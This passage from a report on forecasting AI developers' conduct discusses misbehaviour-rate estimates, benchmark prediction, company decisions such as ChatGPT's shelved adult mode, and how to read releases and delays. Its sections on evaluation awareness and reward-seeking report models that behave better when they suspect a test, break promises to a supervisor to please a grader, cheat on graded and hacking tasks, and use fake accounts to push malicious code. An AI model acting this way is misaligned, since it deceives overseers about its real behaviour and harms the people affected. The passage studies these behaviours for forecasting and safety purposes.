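If the automated search in step 3 had existed before GPT-5.1's release, it would have found calculator hacking then. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew was there.

People outside OpenAI can't replay its logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, forecasts missed the real rate by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider with a modest budget can therefore get a rough idea of which behaviours are common, but little warning of a change.

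### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates weekly while each model was in service. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between successive models. The changes between models were larger than the variation within a model's time in service only among the most variable quarter of categories.

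OpenAI edited the system prompt and made other adjustments during those weeks, so "one deployment" covered several configurations. The weekly swings therefore don't establish that swapping the model matters less than ordinary variation in use. The published figures can't separate the effect of OpenAI's changes from that of users, who ask about different things during exams and over Christmas. If OpenAI's changes caused the swings, behaviour under a fixed configuration is steadier than the weekly figures suggest, and the uncertainty belongs in the forecast of what the developer will do. If users caused them, the uncertainty belongs in the estimate of behaviour under a given configuration.

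Chance probably contributes as well. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were spread evenly. At that volume, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear fewer than three times a week on average. A rise from one case one week to four the next would therefore be almost no evidence that the underlying rate had changed.

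A dated list of system-prompt edits would resolve much of this uncertainty, because the forecaster could compare the weeks before and after each edit. Without one, it is sensible to start from the most recent weeks, give less weight to weeks before a known change, and use a wider range than sampling error alone would justify.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It spoils a forecast if the model behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

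| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how somebody is overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. This may be the method's biggest advantage, since its prompts come from real use and therefore look realistic. The first row shows what the model can tell when asked, and it may not notice as much while working. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

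Newer models are more likely to notice that they may be being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

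A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not act on it. Anthropic's audit came closer to measuring the effect of this awareness on behaviour, by using tools that read the model's internal states. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour.

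A forecaster can at least work out how much it might matter. Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

real rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test)

A measured rate of 1% becomes 1.75% if the share is 43%, and 25% if the share is 96%. The 25% figure is almost certainly too high, because it assumes the model chose to behave well every time it thought about a test, even in passing. Still, the formula shows why a low measured rate deserves little confidence when the model often suspects it is being tested.

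The bias can also make a model look worse in a test than in use. OpenAI gives the example of a model that spots an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the testers reward obedience, and so follows the dangerous instructions it was supposed to refuse.

Even the people who run the tests can disagree about why newer models behave better. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from better training, but not if it comes from awareness of the test.

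### What zero incidents can show

For rare behaviours, the usual test result is that nothing happened. If a behaviour has a true rate of p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ N

A thousand conversations without a given behaviour rule out rates above about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a product with ten million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 incidents daily. A hundred thousand conversations without the behaviour lower the limit to 3 in 100,000, which is still above the real rate of several behaviours that worry developers. For example, GPT-5.2 produced extremist content less than once per 100,000 replies.

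The 95% means that a rate above the limit would have produced at least one incident at least 95% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To get a probability for the rate itself, the forecaster needs a prior, which matters a great deal when there are no incidents. Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count and one trial to the total, which turns 0 in 1,000 into an estimate of 0.05%. Another standard choice, adding one case and two trials, gives 0.1%. If earlier models misbehaved about 5 times in 100,000, a clean run of 1,000 was 95% likely at that rate and should barely change the estimate.

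Graders that miss cases weaken the limit further. If they catch only half, it doubles to 6 ÷ N. Evaluation awareness can weaken it much more. If the model suspected it was being tested in all but 40 of 1,000 runs, the limit based on those 40 is about 7%.

Looking for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes more data than checking for a known one. With about 700,000 real conversations, the 3 ÷ N rule would give a limit of roughly 0.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues set theirs at 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 cases in the sample, because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten cases and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations, so the limit holds if the search catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

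Some failures are too rare to estimate by simulating ordinary conversations. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. Forecasters can instead oversample the conversations in which failure is most likely and then correct for it. If risky conversations are 50 times as common in the sample as in real use, each failure among them counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This works only if the forecaster already knows roughly which conversations are risky, and old conversations may not contain the situations that a new tool creates.

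### Benchmark scores are easier

Scores on capability tests follow a much simpler pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model were enough to reproduce most of the pattern. Their method gives each benchmark two weights, multiplies them by the model's two corresponding numbers, adds the products and converts the sum into a score. From a few of a new model's scores, the method can calculate its two numbers and estimate the rest of its scores.

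Using five well-chosen benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted half of the scores to within 3.93 points out of 100. They chose the benchmarks using the same table of scores on which they tested the predictions, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. In a stricter test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data from before each release, and the median error was 4.83 points. That is close to the best achievable accuracy, since repeating a test can change a score by one to three points and using different testing software can change it by more than five.

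The predictions have the same weaknesses as the published scores they are based on, because companies choose which scores to publish and under what settings. Still, a forecaster who has five scores for a new model can predict a sixth quite well without running any tests.

The same method is unlikely to work for misbehaviour. An error of four points, though small for an exam score, is far too large when estimating the rate of a behaviour that occurs in 0.04% of replies. There is also less reason to expect a common factor. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's hacking tests. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training mattered a good deal.

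### Models that do not exist yet

A forecast for next year may concern a model that the developer has not trained yet. Nobody can run a simulation with it, so the forecaster has to reason from how training changes behaviour. Much of the relevant evidence is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

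A model may learn to please the grader instead of doing what its developer wants. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task.

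They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The team's blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern on a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

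As a check on the method, they applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. More reinforcement learning may therefore raise the risk without making the result inevitable. None of these o3 versions was a released product, so the 87% figure is not a forecast of how often ChatGPT lies.

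Training can also spread a trait that nobody rewards. Suppose 20% of a model's answers sound very confident, and those answers earn an average reward of 0.6 because they happen to be right more often, while the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training copies answers in proportion to their reward, the odds of a confident answer are multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, every round. They start at 1 to 4, and after ten rounds about 61% of answers sound confident. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the general rule for a case like this:

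change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares the equation with actual training. In a small artificial system where the traits were not an explicit part of the reward, those that correlated with high reward spread and those that correlated with low reward faded. The equation closely matched both changes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a broader framework for measuring such pressures. It describes in numbers which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments they have mostly made in words. For example, Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more grader-pleasing, because working out what the grader wants scores well on many kinds of task. A forecaster who learns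 that a developer is scaling up this training could therefore somewhat raise their estimate of how likely this behaviour is. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how common the behaviour was to begin with and how much reward it earned, and developers rarely publish either.

It is also hard to predict where a change will affect behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version unless the prompt said that someone would grade it. Training can also improve behaviour broadly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that, in an OpenAI experiment, devoting a small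 share of training to traits such as truthfulness improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in unrelated fields.

Theory can at best predict the direction of a change, so past changes between versions are a better guide to its size. Williams and colleagues' figures for harmful content include 27 such changes across the GPT-5 series. Just over half changed the rate by a factor of less than 1.5, and four changed it by a factor of more than three. If a behaviour now occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies, a first guess is that the next model's rate has about an even chance of being between 27 and 60, and about a one-in-seven chance of being below 13 or above 120.

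Even this range can be far too narrow. The rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, which Williams and colleagues calculate as an increase of about 18 times. Using GPT-5's rate as the forecast for GPT-5.1 would have given 0.1, while replaying GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 gave 1.3. At rates this low, a few cases make a large difference, so chance may account for part of the rise.

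## Estimating what the developer will decide

The forecaster also needs to estimate the probability of each decision the developer might make, based on its record, its interests and the limits on what it can do.

### From a list of options to a number

A forecaster in mid-October 2025 might want to know how likely OpenAI is to let verified adults generate erotica in ChatGPT by 31 March 2026. Sam Altman had just promised this "adult mode" for December.

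1. List the options. OpenAI could launch in December, launch late but before the deadline, launch something narrower, postpone past the deadline or drop the idea. An announcement draws attention to the first option, so it helps to write down the others before giving any of them a number.
2. Find a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Suppose OpenAI had named a launch month for ten earlier features, and six arrived within three months of it. Ten cases are few, so the forecaster adds one success and two trials, as with rare behaviours, and gets 7/12, or odds of 7 to 5.
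3. Adjust for whatever is unusual about this case, such as the company's incentives, its stated policy, its rivals' moves and its legal duties.
4. Divide the remaining probability among the other options and check that the total is 100%.

It is easy to double count evidence in the third step. The ten earlier features also had optimistic managers and ordinary engineering delays, so those are no reason to move away from the base rate. Erotica was unusual because so many people had reason to object. The investor Mark Cuban, for example, warned that parents would abandon ChatGPT as soon as they believed their children could get past the age check (Fortune, 2025). If objections this strong are 0.7 times as common among features that arrive as among features that don't, the odds fall from 7:5 to roughly even, or 50%.

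A rival's move can make a developer more or less likely to do the same. xAI's chatbot Grok already produced erotica, which gave OpenAI a reason to allow it too. Grok's users then flooded X with "undressing" images, some of minors. The regional bans and threats of legal action that followed, which Thubron describes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, gave OpenAI a reason to wait.

### How well people forecast other people's decisions

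The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested several ways of predicting what people will decide in a conflict. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green used six real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, a sit-in by artists and a steelmaker's investment decision. Participants read a short description of each dispute and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some relied on unaided judgement, while others were game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically.

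A third set of participants, most of them students, acted out the dispute. Each person kept one role while the group negotiated, usually for up to an hour, and the group's decision counted as its forecast. These role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists, 28% for unaided judgement and 27% for picking at random. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a follow-up with eight disputes, five of them from earlier research, found that role-play was still the most accurate method but that game theorists no longer did better than unaided judgement.

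Role-play needs a group of people, but one expert can finish the method tested in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) in about half an hour. The expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each resembles and differs from the present dispute, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert then matches each case's outcome to one of the present dispute's possible outcomes. An administrator uses the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast.

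| Method (eight disputes in each study) | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, unaided | 106 | 32% |
| Experts, structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| The same, with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students, unaided | 357 | 32% |
| Role-play | 105 | 62% |

Leaving the last step to a rule improved accuracy in the 22 cases where the experts' own predictions contradicted the analogies they had just written down. The experts' predictions were right in 25% of these cases, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, was right in 45%. Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor talking the problem over with colleagues improved accuracy.

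There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to AI companies. They cover only eight disputes, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, and they counted experts who could think of no analogy as unaided. Someone who writes up a dispute after it has ended may also unintentionally include the details that turned out to matter, while a group role-playing OpenAI's executives would have to guess who is in the meeting and what they have been told.

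The lists of possible outcomes also left out timing, and many questions about AI developers are about dates. Because nearly everyone picked a single outcome, we can't tell from the studies whether decisions that forecasters give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

Forecasters can also abuse the method through their choice of analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming", a description likely to make people think of false alarms. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". A forecaster who asks for "past cases of AI companies breaking promises" will have the same problem, so it is fairer to ask for "past cases of companies announcing a feature with a date".

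Two of the disputes resemble an AI developer's choices more closely than the rest, but they favour different methods. In the steelmaker's case, where managers argued over how many plants to build, structured analogies scored 38%, barely better than unaided experts at 36%, while role-play scored 59%. The other case, from the 2002 study, set a drug company's board against the consumers of one of its drugs, who were not represented. Game theorists did best in that case, scoring 84% against 76% for role-play. Green suggests that the game theorists did well because the board acted out of self-interest, as standard economic theory assumes.

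Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, set that case aside and compared the methods only on disputes between people in conflicting roles, where game theorists were right 28% of the time and role-players 61%. But an AI company's users don't usually take part in its decisions either. When executives decide among themselves, asking what would serve the company may predict their decision better than the overall averages suggest.

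Even the better methods picked the wrong outcome about four times in ten, so an outsider with one good analogy should rarely put 90% on any one outcome of a contested decision.

### How far to trust a promise

A company's stated plan is often the only direct evidence of what it intends. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

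The 83% is OpenAI's share of the points on a rubric, and the researchers could award points only for what they could see. Many of the promises were vague, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them, so a low score can mean that a company did little or that it published little. The ranking is a reason to expect more from OpenAI than from Apple on a similar promise, but a company's score isn't the probability that it will keep the promise.

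A promise that includes an outside check deserves more trust because a company can less easily break it unnoticed. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Once the companies name their auditors, or fail to, a forecaster will have six new cases for a base rate of kept promises.

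Companies can also release a promised product that falls short of what they promised. OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the promised guardrails did not work as described in tests by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group. A forecast therefore needs separate probabilities for whether OpenAI will launch a safeguard and whether the safeguard will work.

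Companies can rewrite the promises in their safety frameworks. Besides dropping persuasion, OpenAI's April 2025 revision says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A forecast of OpenAI's safeguards therefore depends partly on other companies. If there is a 30% chance that a rival releases such a system this year and a 20% chance that OpenAI would then relax its requirements, this route adds six percentage points to the probability of weaker safeguards.

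Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3 dropped the unconditional promise to pause whatever other developers did, and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. Anyone who had treated the 2023 promise as permanent would have needed a new forecast.

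The dates of these revisions give a crude base rate. Anthropic's major versions came out in September 2023, October 2024 and February 2026, and OpenAI's in December 2023 and April 2025. The three gaps average 15 months. If revisions arrive at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in the next 12 months is

1 − e^(−12/15) ≈ 55%

Three gaps are very little data, and the rate is probably not constant. A company has the most reason to revise a rule when the rule is about to block something the company wants to do. Outsiders are also most likely to be relying on the rule at that point.

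### Adult mode, month by month

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it rolled out age checks more fully (quoted in Butts, *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*). In December he declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT until the first quarter of 2026 (Shrivastava, *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*). That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, gave the first quarter as the new launch date, on the condition that OpenAI improve its age prediction first, Storyboard18 reported.

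OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January, and a report on LexisNexis repeated the first-quarter date. In early March the company postponed adult mode again, without giving a new date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying that other work had priority but OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults". On 16 March, Tech Times' *OpenAI Will Launch a 'Naughty' Version of ChatGPT for Adults Despite Oppositions* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a text-only version was still planned. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company wanted long-term research before deciding. In September there was still no launch date.

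A forecaster might have followed this news with two questions, one for each deadline. The probabilities below are illustrative and much easier to choose with hindsight.

| Date | News | Launch by 31 March 2026 | Launch by 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | None yet | 3% | 10% |
| 14 October | Promised for December | 50% | 70% |
| December | Moved to the first quarter | 40% | 65% |
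| January 2026 | Age prediction begins | 45% | 68% |
| Early March | Postponed without a date | 3% | 45% |
| 16 March | Text-only version still planned | 2% | 47% |
| 26 March | On hold indefinitely | Under 1% | 8% |
| 6 September | Still no date | Settled: no | 3% |

The December delay justified only a modest change in the forecast, because the new date was still before the first deadline. If such a delay was two-thirds as likely when OpenAI would launch by March as when it would not, even odds become 2 to 3, or 40%. Age prediction arrived in January, which satisfied part of Simo's condition. A likelihood ratio of 1.25 for that evidence raises the forecast to about 45%.

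By early March, weeks without a launch would have lowered the March forecast to perhaps 30%. A company rarely postpones a feature without setting a new date and then launches it within four weeks, so the second postponement was strong evidence against a March launch. With a likelihood ratio of 1 to 15, the forecast falls to about 3%. The postponement was much weaker evidence against a launch later in the year, because competing priorities can pass in a few months and OpenAI had repeated that it believed in the idea. The statement of 26 March barely changed the March forecast but greatly lowered the December one, because "long-term research" does not usually finish by the end of the year.

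A careful outsider could have been more doubtful from the start, because what OpenAI promised in October depended on two unfinished pieces of technology, an age check and a model that could write erotica safely. Neither worked well enough. The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. With 100 million underage users a week, it could have let through about 12 million. A launch date is weaker evidence when engineers still have to work out how to build the product.

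OpenAI's other decisions were informative too. The company announced the end of Sora, its video app, on the Monday of the week it shelved adult mode. Both moves were part of a retreat from what it called "side quests". A forecaster who saw the Sora news should have lowered the probability of adult mode launching that same day.

### What the law rules out

Laws can rule out an option for a developer in one place but not in another. When OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously on a user's behalf, in September 2026, they weren't available to individual users in the European Union, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* gives regulation as the reason. A forecast of how Dots will treat individual users in Germany therefore depends first on the probability that those users will have access.

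The failure of a bill can widen a company's options. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, which would have required guardrails for minors using companion chatbots. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025) pointed out that Altman promised erotica for ChatGPT less than 24 hours later. Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, so she had reason to connect the two events, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. Still, the veto removed one possible obstacle, which a forecast made the day before the veto should have taken into account.

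The two main state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly regulate what large developers disclose. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law sets a maximum misbehaviour rate or a minimum refusal rate.

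These laws make some options very unlikely, such as releasing a leading model with no published framework or rewriting the framework in secret. A forecaster should still give each a 1% or 2% chance rather than zero, because companies sometimes break laws, courts suspend them and legislatures postpone them.

The laws also change how developers are likely to break their promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework commits a violation, but one that revises the framework and publishes its reasons usually does not. If a framework forbids something the company badly wants to do, the company is now more likely to revise the framework than to ignore it. The fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and NDTV cites revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 20 minutes of revenue. Lawsuits, bad publicity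 and the loss of business customers are probably stronger deterrents.

### What insiders know and what prices reveal

In January 2026, an outsider could see Simo's launch date and the new age checks, and might reasonably have put adult mode's chances at 45%. People inside OpenAI knew more. Powered by AI's *OpenAI abandons yet another side quest* (2026) reports that executives had a heated meeting that month with the company's council of advisers, one of whom warned that OpenAI might be building a "sexy suicide coach". The advisers were unanimously against the feature, according to The Decoder. Anyone at that meeting would have had good reason to make a lower estimate.

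Such knowledge can leak out through prediction markets. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price in cents is roughly the percentage chance that traders give the event. Someone who knows that the event will happen can buy at 60 cents and collect a dollar, and the buying pushes the price up. Other traders see the rise but can't tell whether it came from an employee, a rumour or one wealthy trader's optimism. In a market with little money in it, a single large bet can move the price as much as real news.

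Forecasters are uncertain about some company decisions almost entirely because they lack inside information. In early September 2026, the exchange Kalshi ran one market on whether OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, before October, and another on whether it would release a model called GPT-6 or higher by then. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) gives prices of 98 to 99 cents for the first and 87 to 89 cents for the second. If Astra was the only candidate for the name, the traders' probability that OpenAI would call it GPT-6 was about 89% (88 divided by 98.5). OpenAI did call it GPT-6 Astra, as anyone who had seen the launch materials would already have known.

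A leak can move a market price in a similar way to an insider's trade. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reports that Polymarket's probability of an announcement by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The odds rose by a factor of about seven. A forecaster who had moved to the new price should not raise the forecast again on reading about the leak, because the price already included it.

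Insiders have an advantage only in knowing what the company has already decided or discovered. In mid-March 2026, OpenAI was still describing adult mode to reporters as a text-only product, and within ten days it had shelved the plan. In September, the day before its annual developer conference, it stopped the rollout of a new version of Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. NDTV reports that the model often ignored instructions. The researchers knew about the problem before any outside trader could, but even they may not have known whether the executives would act on it.

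How much weight to give a market price depends on whether the developer has already made the decision. A week before launch, a model's name is settled and dozens of people know it, so an outsider who disagrees with the market should usually move most of the way to its price. Probably nobody at OpenAI knows whether the company will allow erotica two years from now, so traders in that market would be working from the same promises, laws and past cases as everyone else.

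## Reading releases, delays and silence as evidence

Outsiders can learn more about a system from a release, a delay or a silence when the developer's decision depended more on its private test results.

### What a release shows

Suppose 70% of the models a developer considers releasing are sound, meaning their misbehaviour rates are below a limit the forecaster has set. A committee reviews each candidate and passes 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the developer releases 665 sound models and 120 unsound ones, so a released model has about an 85% chance (665/785) of being sound.

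Now suppose a rival launches something better, and under pressure the committee starts releasing 90% of unsound models. It releases 270 of them along with the same 665 sound ones, and the chance that a released model is sound falls to 71%. Outsiders now learn almost nothing from a release, because the company would have released nearly any model.

| Committee | Unsound models passed | Chance that a released model is sound | Chance that a rejected model is sound |
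|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 85% | 16% |
| Under pressure | 90% | 71% | 54% |

A committee needs more than good intentions to be strict in this sense. If its tests miss the fault, as OpenAI's did with the flattering GPT-4o update, a careful committee will pass as many unsound models as a careless one.

Outsiders rarely know which kind of committee a company has. A forecaster who thinks the two kinds are equally likely can average their pass rates for unsound models, which gives 65%, and a release then raises the probability of soundness to 77%. If the company has released ten candidates in a row without rejecting any, the probability that its committee is the lax one rises from 50% to 85%. The next release is then weaker evidence and raises the probability of soundness only to 73%.

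That calculation assumes that outsiders would have heard about a rejection, but often they wouldn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, in its August 2026 risk report and has no plans to ship it. Without that disclosure, an outsider counting Anthropic's releases would have missed Model 2.

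Forecasters can easily count a release twice. If the 70% comes from the record of models the company has already released, it already reflects the committee's work, so the forecaster shouldn't raise it again. Similarly, if the committee relied mainly on test results that the company then published, a forecaster who has read them learns little more from the launch.

### What a delay shows

Companies delay sound models as well as unsound ones, because they run short of computing power or want to avoid a rival's launch day. If a developer delays 50% of unsound models and 20% of sound ones, a delay multiplies the odds of soundness by 20/50. Odds of 7 to 3 (70%) become 2.8 to 3 (48%). This estimate applies to the model at the time of the delay, and the developer may fix any fault before launch.

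A developer may also delay a release for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave it only to cybersecurity firms, because the model could find unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. In Anthropic's tests, it took fewer mistaken or overeager actions than earlier models. A forecaster who treated the decision as a rejection by the strict committee would have cut the probability that Mythos was sound from 70% to 16%, even though the decision was evidence about its capabilities. Before updating, it helps to list the possible reasons for a delay and what each would mean for the question.

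The company's explanation is one of those reasons, and the forecaster has to decide how much to believe it. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi believed Anthropic because it had demonstrated numerous bugs in public, the world's largest technology and security companies were cooperating, and a false claim would have backfired quickly.

A developer's explanation for a delay is also more believable if the developer gave something up by waiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces his account and notes that he conceded people could suggest ulterior motives for such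 choices. The delay is strong evidence for the stated reason only if a company without that reason would have been unwilling to give up as much. If Anthropic had lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone in February, it would have given up much less by waiting.

### The best of several readings

Before a release, a developer often has several versions of a model and picks the one with the best test results. Suppose it has five versions, each of which misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies. Testing each on 25,000 replies gives a standard error of about 20 per 100,000, so the measured rates will differ by chance, and the lowest of the five will average about 77. If the developer releases that version and publishes its measured rate, the published rate will on average be about a quarter too low, even though every test was fair.

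The more versions the developer tries, the larger the error:

| Versions tested | Average of the lowest reading (true rate 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 89 |
| 5 | 77 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 27 | 60 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever people choose the option with the best estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

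Real differences between the options shrink the disappointment, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made the original figures too small. When the three true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22 in the original paper. For three versions of a chatbot with true rates of 80, 100 and 120 per 100,000, the chosen version's true rate would on average be about 11 per 100,000 worse than its test result. The developer would still pick the best version 73% of the time, so it is sensible to choose by test result, but a mistake to treat the winning result as the true rate.

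The developer can avoid the problem by testing the chosen version again on new conversations and publishing only the second reading. Outsiders usually have to make the correction themselves. Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does an independent paper from 2007 that *The optimizer's curse* (2026) compares with theirs. In its simplest form, this means pulling each reading towards the average of the group it came from:

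estimate = average + (reading − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true rates and E is the variance of the measurement errors. If the true rates vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the standard error is also 20, the forecaster should expect a version's true rate to differ from 100 by half as much as its reading does. The lowest of five readings would then average 67, and the true rate of that version would average about 84. To make this correction, the forecaster needs a realistic estimate of how much versions differ, and past releases are the obvious source. The forecaster doesn't need to know how many versions the developer tried, which developers seldom reveal.

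### Twenty-seven private models

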